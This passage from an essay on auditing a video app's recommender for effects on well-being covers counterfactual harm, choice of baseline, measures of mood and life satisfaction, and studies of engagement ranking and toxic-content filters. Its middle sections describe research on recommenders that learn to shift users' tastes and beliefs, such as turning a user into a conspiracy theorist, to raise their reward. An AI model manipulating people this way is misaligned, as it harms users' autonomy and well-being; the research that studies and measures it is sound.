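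Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions. Li and colleagues assume a correlation between each person's outcomes under the two conditions, so that someone who sleeps well with one feed tends to sleep well with the other. For example, a bedtime reminder might raise average sleep by ten minutes, with sleep following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour in both groups. Their formula implies that the reminder would reduce sleep for 45% of viewers if the correlation were zero, 35% if it were 0.9, and 12% if it were 0.99. The trial data would look the same in all three cases. Li and colleagues accept that researchers cannot estimate the correlation from data, and recommend trying a range of values.

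Information about people from before the trial can also help narrow the bounds. If age and past sleep predict very well who will sleep badly under each feed, an auditor can compute bounds for each kind of viewer and combine them. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) report some success with this approach for two-valued outcomes, but expect less from it for continuous outcomes such as hours of sleep.

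### A ranking that runs in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud also argue that counterfactual harm is a poor basis for decisions, even if one could measure it. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, who can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud rank the results from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. The table gives their invented results for each treatment and its average utility on three scales.

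| Treatment | Results | Equal steps | Cure far above any infection | Drug resistance close to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively drug-resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

In Sawant and Stensrud's example, doctors switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients would gain from it as would lose. Strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment, so doctors switch to them. Weak antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with strong ones, so doctors switch again. But after both switches, between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are worse off than they would have been with no treatment, so under the same rule doctors would go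 back to no treatment.

As an alternative, Sawant and Stensrud call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. Each treatment then has a single expected utility, so the ranking cannot be circular. A trial can also estimate the difference without any assumption about how outcomes under different treatments pair up. But the ranking depends on the utility scale. On the first scale in the table, which numbers the results 1 to 6, all three treatments tie. On the second, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, while the third reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud say a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments.

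Defenders of the counterfactual account can best reply that the circle comes from counting the people harmed or benefited without weighing how much. A patient whom strong antibiotics save from death counts the same as one who avoids nausea by taking weak ones. Sawant and Stensrud concede that their measure ignores the size of harms and benefits. Richens and colleagues' formulas include it, and since expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, ranking by that difference cannot produce a circle either.

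Defenders can add that the example changes the baseline halfway through, from no treatment to strong antibiotics. If the baseline stays at no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and weak ones harm between 2/3 and 5/6. Even a simple count of patients then favors strong antibiotics over weak ones, and the ranking is no longer circular.

I find this reply convincing about the circle, but it doesn't make the share of people harmed any easier to measure. It also makes the choice of baseline more important, especially for anyone who weighs harm more heavily than benefit. Beckers and colleagues recount a similar argument among statisticians over personalised medicine. Dawid and Senn would treat a patient whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl would also consider how many patients the treatment harms, and give those harms more weight. An auditor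 can report results without settling that argument, by giving the net effect as the main estimate and the share harmed as a range, with any assumptions used to narrow it.

### One feed, four baselines

An auditor could compare the video app's recommender feed with no feed, a chronological feed, the previous version, or the best feed the company could feasibly build. The table shows how four imaginary viewers would fare in each case, on a utility scale from 0 to 10. A real auditor could never fill in the viewers' columns. Benefit, harm and net effect are averages across the viewers, comparing the current feed with each baseline.

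| | Amina | Ben | Carla | Dev | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | | | |
| No feed | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Chronological feed | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Last version | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Best feasible feed | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

Compared with no feed, the current feed makes no difference on average. Amina gains a lot because she has found friends through it, and Ben loses just as much because he stays up watching. The current feed is worse on average than a chronological feed, but compared with the last version it is better and harms nobody. Everyone would be better off with the best feasible feed. All four results are correct, so a company, a campaigner and a newspaper could each quote a different one.

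The no-feed baseline is the right one for a parent deciding whether a child should have the app, but the auditor also has to specify how it treats the rival app and other people's use. If Amina alone gives up the app, she loses touch with friends who still talk about its videos every day. If all of them gave it up, they might meet in the park. The app could therefore leave every viewer better off than if they alone gave it up, but worse off than if nobody had it.

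Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one isolates the effect of the ranking, since the viewer keeps the app, the accounts she follows and the habit of opening it. This comparison would suit a legislator deciding whether to make companies offer a chronological feed. However, a chronological feed has its own bias towards accounts that post often, and it has nothing to show a new viewer who follows nobody.

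Engineers deciding whether to release an update naturally compare it with the last version, but this baseline can hide a steady decline over many updates. If each of ten updates costs viewers two minutes of sleep a night, each audit has to detect a loss of only two minutes, which is easy to miss, although viewers lose twenty in total. The tuberculosis circle can also occur here. If a company releases every update that helps more viewers than it harms, most viewers could still be worse off after several updates than they were at the start. Keeping one old version as a fixed baseline would reveal both problems.

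The best feasible feed sets the highest standard and is the hardest to specify, because nobody has built it. It also raises the question of whether falling short of the best counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems odd to say that Batman harmed him. It would be more reasonable to say so if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip has more reason to complain in the United States, where he can expect one, than in much of Europe.

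Likewise, if the company knows that turning off autoplay at midnight would give Ben back his sleep at little cost, he can reasonably expect it to do so, and its failure looks like harm. If the improvement would instead take ten years of research, the company has merely failed to benefit him. This baseline is therefore most useful for judging whether a company has done enough with what it knows.

No formula determines which baseline to use. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, just as drug researchers must decide whether to compare a drug with a placebo or an existing drug. Each extra baseline costs money, since it usually requires another group in the trial. If the audit is meant to tell the public whether the app is good for its viewers, I would always include the no-feed baseline, because the other three cannot show that people would be better off without the product.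 A company that published only the comparison with its last version could truthfully say that the update had harmed none of these four viewers, even though Ben still slept worse than he would without the app.

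## Changes in people's minds as outcomes

The formulas for harm and benefit take a person's utility as given, so the auditor still has to decide what goes into it. Lost sleep is a physical outcome, but most of the video app's other effects are in the viewer's mind. An audit could record how she feels from moment to moment, how satisfied she is with her life, how lonely or depressed she is, whether her beliefs are true, whether she can stick to her own plans, and what she wants.

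People broadly agree which direction is better for everything on that list except wants. It is better to be cheerful than miserable, and better to know that a vaccine works than to think it's a hoax. But if six months of using the app turn a football fan into a boxing fan, the change alone doesn't show whether she is better or worse off. She also judges the app by what she wants, so a change in her wants can change her opinion of it even if nothing else in her life is different.

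### What each theory of well-being would measure

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain, so they would have the auditor measure feelings. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants, so the auditor would ask what she wants and check whether she got it. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. They would have the auditor test what a person knows and find out how often she sees her friends.

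Suppose a viewer's parents live in a city under bombardment, and every evening the app shows her accurate footage from their district. She feels dreadful afterwards and loses sleep, so a hedonist would say the app harms her. A desire theorist would say it benefits her, because she badly wants to know what is happening there. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh her knowledge against her lost sleep.

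Another viewer's feed fills up with entertaining but false videos about secret bases on the moon. He enjoys them, which a hedonist counts as good for him, but he now believes falsehoods, which is bad for him on most objective-list theories. A desire theorist has to find out whether the viewer wants the videos more than the truth.

Life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of her life as a whole, does not fit neatly into any of these theories. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020) groups it with pleasant and unpleasant feelings as "hedonic" well-being, but how satisfied a person is with her life can differ from how she feels. For example, the parent of a newborn may be exhausted and irritable most of the day and still be very satisfied with life.

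An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, but one who measures only mood has in effect assumed that hedonism is true. The verdict is the same on every theory if feelings, satisfied wants and objective goods all improve. When they conflict, the auditor should report them separately.

### Instruments and their weaknesses

To measure momentary feeling, researchers send prompts to people's phones at random times of day, typically with the question "How are you feeling right now?" and a scale from very bad to very good. People answer on the spot, so they don't have to remember how they felt. However, they skip prompts when they are busy, asleep or upset, and the missing answers may differ from the rest. In an audit of an app, the prompts may also lead people to open the app, since they already have their phones in hand.

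The UK's Office for National Statistics measures life satisfaction by asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Answers depend partly on what people have just been thinking about, so an earlier question about their marriage can change their answers. Asking the life satisfaction question first, in every group, reduces this problem. Work, health and family affect the answer much more than one app is likely to, so a small trial could easily miss a real effect of the app.

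Clinical scales measure symptoms. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, people report how often in the last two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and doctors often look further when the total reaches 10. The questionnaire is designed to find people who may be ill. Many healthy people score close to zero, so it can hardly register an improvement in them. Two of the questions are about sleep and tiredness, so an app that only kept people awake could raise their scores by as much as six points without making them sadder.

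A common question about loneliness is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Some people are embarrassed to admit that they do. The answer also reflects the gap between the company a person has and the company she wants, so her score could improve because she sees more of her friends or because she no longer cares about seeing them.

Knowledge tests check beliefs with items such as "True or false: the measles vaccine causes autism." A person who guesses will be right half the time, and one who answers at home can look up the answer. Some people also give the answer that suits their political side. Adding a "don't know" option and asking how sure people are helps separate ignorance from false belief. The results also depend on the choice of items, since the same feed could teach people about volcanoes and mislead them about vaccines.

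The easiest way to measure self-control is to compare what a person plans with what they then do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that Meta could ask users, "how much time would you want to spend next month on Facebook?" If a user says ten hours and then spends 25, she has overshot by 15. But if she gives up, plans 25 hours for the following month and spends 25 again, the gap disappears even though her self-control hasn't improved.

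### IEEE 7010-2020

In May 2020, the engineering association IEEE (2020) published a recommended practice for choosing and using such measures to assess how AI affects human well-being, and it still lists the document as active. IEEE ranks a recommended practice as stronger than a guide but less strict than a full standard. Schiff and colleagues, members of the working group that produced the document, quote its definition of well-being as "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing", with people's economic needs met in a thriving environment.

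IEEE 7010 divides well-being into twelve domains: affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. It provides sample indicators for each, taken from established surveys, which makes it more useful for measurement than the components in ISO/IEC's report.

The assessment is a cycle of five activities. For the video app, it would go as follows:

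1. The company writes down what the app does, what need it meets, who uses it (as intended or not), who else it affects, and what good or harm is likely. It then puts these questions to viewers, parents and teachers.
2. It builds a dashboard of indicators. For each one it records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes to the wording.
3. It collects data before people use the app and repeatedly afterwards, from users, from others affected, and from statistically similar people.
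4. It looks for changes over time and differences between groups, and uses the results to improve the app.
5. It repeats the process, revising the indicators as it learns.

The first activity could uncover effects that the engineers had never considered. The third is weaker than a randomised trial because users choose the app. Schiff and colleagues accept that attributing a change to one product is hard, but see this as a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it. They also note that some indicators were designed for whole countries and may need adapting to a product's users. IEEE 7010 doesn't specify everything a company should do in response to the results, and no examples of its use existed when Schiff and colleagues wrote.

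Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, propose assessing well-being before and after an AI system's release, with outside groups involved throughout. In their hypothetical example, a company develops an assistant that suggests games, stories and online content for parents and children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but recognises that parents might spend less time with their children. Measuring the children's mood would not be enough, since a child might happily use an assistant that had replaced his father at bedtime. Havrda and Rakova also warn that people game metrics, which is a reason to keep revising the metrics used.

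### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen originated the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it. It evaluates a life by what the person is able to do and be, rather than by feelings or satisfied wants. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) explains this with the standard example of two people who go without food, one fasting and the other starving. Only the one who is fasting could eat. Similarly, two viewers may have identical logs showing four hours of viewing a night, even though only one of them could stop if she tried.

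Whether a resource gives someone a real option depends on what the literature calls conversion factors. These can be personal (such as being able to read), social (such as norms about what girls may do) or environmental. A bicycle greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands but is little use in a desert.

Ratti and Graves turn the idea into an internal audit of medical AI. The auditors ask which conversion factors patients need to benefit, and how the design deals with them. In one example, an AI tool uses health records to choose diabetic patients for a programme that delivers healthy meals. If the designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the programme may fail homeless patients. Discarding badly scanned records could also exclude patients from poorer areas. In the proposed audit, developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages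 relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists analyse those passages, then discuss design changes with the developers.

This could catch a bad assumption before anyone is hurt, but it examines the design rather than the results. To find out whether patients had more control over their health, someone would still have to compare them with similar patients outside the programme. Options that people don't take are also hard to observe. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and says a government must secure a threshold level of each for everyone, but Ratti and Graves note that the threshold is unclear.

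The approach does have an advantage when people's wants have adapted to their situation. A viewer who has lost touch with her friends and stopped missing them may report that she is satisfied, but an auditor who asked whether she had anyone to call in an emergency would still detect the loss.

### When the app changes what people want

An induced preference change occurs when the system serving a person's wants changes those wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how this can happen in a loop in which a recommender nudges people towards certain content, their behaviour affects their preferences, and the recommender responds to the new behaviour.

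Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated the process. Their simulated users chose items that matched their tastes, and their tastes then drifted towards whatever the recommender seemed likely to offer. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximise long-run engagement. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably and could therefore yield more engagement, so training rewarded the long-run recommender for pushing users towards those tastes. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also moved tastes in that direction, but less strongly.

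The researchers scored the chosen items by three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random selection of content. They called the last set "natural" and used it to approximate the tastes users would have without a recommender. They also trained versions of both recommenders that gave equal weight to all three scores.

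| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that pursued long-run engagement scored best when judged by the tastes its users had at the time, which it had helped to create, and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes. An auditor who only asked users whether they liked their current feed would have ranked it first. Training the recommender on all three scores prevented most of the damage but reduced its engagement score by about 30%.

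These users were simulated, and the researchers built in an incentive to change the users' tastes. The results therefore show that this kind of harm is possible and that the right comparison can detect it, but not how common it is on real platforms. The researchers also tested whether a model trained only on users' past choices could predict the harm. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but for one of them it estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

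Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on manipulation that "natural" tastes depend on what counts as having no recommender, and that people might become more polarised even without the system. A randomised trial avoids having to simulate natural tastes, because the baseline group shows how wants change, on average, under the stated alternative, but the auditor still has to say whose wants count.

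### The earlier self and the later self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this choice mathematically. The usual model of a learning system contains states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ comes with its own reward function. If R(θ, step) is the score that a person in state θ gives to a step, the same history can have at least three totals:

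- by the earlier self: the sum of R(θ₀, step) over all steps, where θ₀ is her state at the start
- by the self at each moment: the sum of R(θₜ, step), where θₜ is her state at that step
- by the later self: the sum of R(θₙ, step), where θₙ is her state at the end

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he scores each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's view at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. Using only his later self's scores is even worse. He approves of every exposure, including the first, so converting him gives a positive total after a single step.

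Judging the system by Bob's earlier wants would protect him here, but not if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned those wants. The system would then keep him that way, and pull him back if he began to change his mind. People can also be wrong about what the life they want will be like. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he hates it. If we judge the assistant by his original ambition, it should keep him writing poetry forever.

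Having a system plan less far ahead helps only in some cases. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is irreversible, a system scored at each moment by the person's current preferences will always act to change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences yield a higher average score. A system that plans only one step ahead has less opportunity to do this, but it will still serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

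The auditor can't tell from the mathematics which changes are bad. Suppose the system gets Bob into exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates exercise at first but comes to love it. The numbers could be the same, but most people would say that the system had benefited him. The auditor therefore has to defend a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise.

### What people wish they wanted

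One way to avoid choosing between the two selves is to ask people how they would like their wants to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that no solution can work without this information. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept his tastes fixed would do him a disservice, because he would welcome learning to enjoy mushrooms.

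This test works well in Bob's case, since he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist but might well want to enjoy exercise. Ashton and Franklin also say that such wishes are more stable than ordinary wants. Walking past a burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

However, the wishes can change too. A viewer might join the app hoping to lose interest in celebrity gossip, then watch hundreds of videos that mock self-improvement and stop wanting to change. If the auditor asks about the viewer's wishes only at the end, the app passes. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could get around their test this way, and leave open how easy it would be. Asking before people start using the app solves that problem, but some wishes are harmful to begin with. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely wish she wanted less food, and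 a feed that reduced her appetite could kill her.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system whose users' wants can change, and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious. The most cautious requires that every self the person could become rates the system at least as highly as no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, so the test is too strict for designing products, but it works well for sorting an audit's findings. If the earlier self, the later self and the person's original wishes all favour the app over the baseline, the auditor can report a benefit without deciding which has authority. If they disagree, the auditor should report the disagreement and explain any choice between them. Auditors therefore need to ask people in both groups, at the start and again at the end, what they want and what they wish they wanted.

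### Influence and manipulation

Almost any system influences the people who use it, and sometimes that is its purpose. A program that chooses maths exercises is useless if it doesn't change what its students believe about maths. Carroll and colleagues therefore reject the view that all intentional influence is manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person is aware of it and accepts it, and coercion if she is aware of it but doesn't accept it. Manipulation is at least partly hidden from her. It doesn't have to involve deception. Someone can manipulate a friend into not flying by telling him about recent plane crashes that really happened.

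Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works, which conflicts with the view that manipulation requires secrecy. A viewer may know that autoplay takes advantage of her tiredness and still watch until two in the morning. An auditor can allow for both views by reporting what viewers knew and whether knowing made any difference.

Carroll and colleagues discuss four kinds of evidence of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if changing people would increase the system's reward in training. Auditors can look for one by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's state of mind. But a system may never learn to exploit such a path, so an incentive alone does not prove manipulation.

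By intent they mean that the system's behaviour can be understood as planning for an effect, without claiming that it has a mind. One test they discuss is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An auditor with enough access could retrain the video app's recommender on simulated users whose tastes never change. If the retrained version stopped promoting outrage, this would suggest that the original promoted it because doing so changed people's tastes. If the retrained version still promoted outrage, the original was probably just serving tastes people already had.

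It is hard to tell from viewers' answers whether a feed's influence is covert, because they may misunderstand how the app works or say yes to a leading question. A better test is to explain the feed's likely effects to a random half of the viewers and see whether they use it differently from the other half. If most of them turn off the recommendations, the influence probably depended on viewers not knowing about these effects.

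Carroll and colleagues use the same counterfactual definition of harm as Richens and colleagues, and accept that deciding which changes in belief or preference are harmful involves value judgements. Not every definition of manipulation requires harm. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form increases registrations partly because people can't be bothered to change it back, and some would call that a beneficial manipulation.

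A trial that finds worse beliefs or unwanted tastes among the app's viewers is evidence of harmful influence. To show manipulation, the auditor would also need evidence about what viewers understood and how the recommender came to behave as it does. Getting evidence about the recommender usually requires the company's cooperation. Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no agreed definition of manipulation by AI and no reliable tool for measuring it. An auditor without inside access should therefore report the harm and leave open whether it was manipulation. The harm to viewers is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because a recommender that has learned to meet its objective by changing people may find another way to do so after engineers block the first.

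## Why engagement is a poor measure of benefit

Companies that rank feeds by engagement often assume that people do more of what they value. Economists use "revealed preferences" for wants inferred from behaviour and "stated preferences" for wants that people report. The two can conflict, as when Netflix users asked for documentaries but watched crime shows.

### How a feed ranks posts

A typical feed starts with a pool of posts it could show. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to click, like, reply or keep watching. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first:

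score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + w₄ × P(stays two minutes)

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

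Suppose a woman's friend has posted a video of his first piano recital and a stranger has posted an insult about people from her town. The probabilities and weights in the table are invented.

| | Weight | Friend's recital | Stranger's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Like | 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Stays two minutes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Score | | 1.5 | 2.5 |

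The insult goes to the top of her feed, although she would rather not have seen it. The predictions may all be accurate, since she is more likely to open the insult, read the comments and write an angry reply. Raising the weight on likes from 2 to 10 would put the recital first, by 3.9 to 2.9. But the engineers can't tell from engagement data alone which weight is better for her.

### Two selves in one person

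*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host with a bowl of crisps. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host concludes that she loves crisps and refills the bowl to please her, but she was hoping he would take it away. A company that cared only about its users' happiness could make the same mistake if it judged their happiness by their engagement.

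In one model of engagement, each person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets value from the items until it has had enough, and after that each item only uses up time.

Suppose a clip on the video app is worth 1.6 to a viewer while she is still interested, and she could have spent the same time on something worth 0.6. Each clip then leaves her better off by 1. With one version of the app, she watches ten clips and stops, for a total benefit of 10. A second version is much harder to leave, so she watches the same ten clips and then another twenty that she doesn't want. Those twenty are worth nothing to her, so each leaves her worse off by 0.6. The total benefit falls to 10 − 12 = −2, even though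 her use has tripled.

A third version might be so good that she stays interested for all thirty clips, for a total value of 30. The company would log thirty clips for both the second and third versions.

In the general formulas, q is the chance that the reflective self still wants more after each item, and p is the chance that the item hooks the impulsive self. The average value of an item is v, and the value of the time it takes is W.

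expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she doesn't. Raising q increases both use and value, as long as an item is worth more than the time it takes, but raising p increases use and reduces value. In the example, q is 0.9 for the first two versions, while p is 0 for the first and about 0.95 for the second.

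The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. A viewer who foresaw a loss of 2 would stay away, so she would have the thirty-clip session only if she misjudged it or if something, such as a clip embedded in another site, drew her in before she could decide. With these numbers, if engineers kept making the feed harder to leave, her sessions would grow from ten clips to almost 27, and she would quit the app once the unwanted part averaged more than about 17 clips. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company changes only p, the feed with the most engagement is worth nothing to the user.

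Engagement can mislead even when viewers don't act on impulse. A viewer who watches thirty bland clips, each with a benefit of 0.2, gains 6 in total, which is less than they would gain from ten good clips.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is disputable. A nurse who meant to read after a night shift but laughed at silly videos instead may not have made a mistake. The model also can't show how often real feeds lengthen sessions in ways that are bad for users, because that depends on what the feeds contain.

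### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking from the outside. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan and recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

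Participants rated the tweets from both lists in random order. For each one, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side and whether the tweet changed how they felt about each side. The table shows how the engagement-based list differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

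| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

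Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one, which makes it an improvement by revealed preference. By users' own reports, however, it was barely better overall and worse for political tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test rankings for their ability to bring users back. But readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety.

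These were reactions to single tweets, and they may not last. Longer experiments that replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. The Twitter study's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts it has shown them and may learn to write the kind of tweet it promotes.

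### The costs of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third list for each person. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one.

However, this feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had less abuse of the reader's own side but about as much abuse of the opposing side. A feed ranked this way could make people feel better while showing them less of what their opponents think. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a company with millions of posts might find more that were both civil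 and from the other side. Even with these twenty, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

People may also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about cases they hadn't considered, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview, 29% preferred the feed built from their first description, and the rest were neutral. Among people who revised their description using only written instructions, preferences were split almost evenly. An auditor who asks one quick question may therefore get a poor account of what someone wants.

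### Hiding toxic posts

If angry posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements in July 2022. All participants installed a browser extension. After two weeks, it began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random half of them, and it did so for six weeks. The researchers counted a text as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten people would find it so rude or disrespectful that it might drive someone out of a discussion.

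The extension hid about 7% of the posts and comments that these participants would have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and they saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. Their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, which may have benefited people outside the experiment.

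On the revealed-preference view, the participants used Facebook less because it had become worse for them. Another explanation is that people dislike toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments. The final survey found no significant effect on well-being, but only about half the participants answered it, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of welfare with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would need to do a later task that involved reading similar posts. People seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones, though the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount, and people found a profane post more entertaining than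 a similar one without the swearing. Toxicity drew clicks, but whether it left people worse off seemed to depend on the kind. The paper's 2025 abstract said that engagement and welfare are "not necessarily aligned", but the abstract of the May 2026 revision no longer mentioned welfare.

A newer experiment complicates the picture. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. The filter worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal share of posts at random had no such effect, so disruption to the feed was probably not the cause. Loneliness also rose, and the researchers suggest that the filter had removed some of what people's friends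 and political allies were talking about.

If this filter reduced use, as the one in 2022 did, engagement and mental health fell together. The result comes from a single working paper and needs to be replicated, but it is a good reason not to assume that a feed people use less must be better for them.

### A product people wish nobody had

People may choose to use an app after careful thought and still be worse off because it exists, for example if their friends would otherwise meet in the park. Suppose a student's well-being would be 10 if nobody on campus had the app, 4 if everyone but her had it, and 6 if everyone had it. Once the others have joined, she joins too and would need compensation to leave, even though her well-being is 4 points lower than if nobody had the app.

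*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap and describes an experiment that looked for one among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using the app. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw a random amount and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, so both apps were valuable to them by the usual economic measure.

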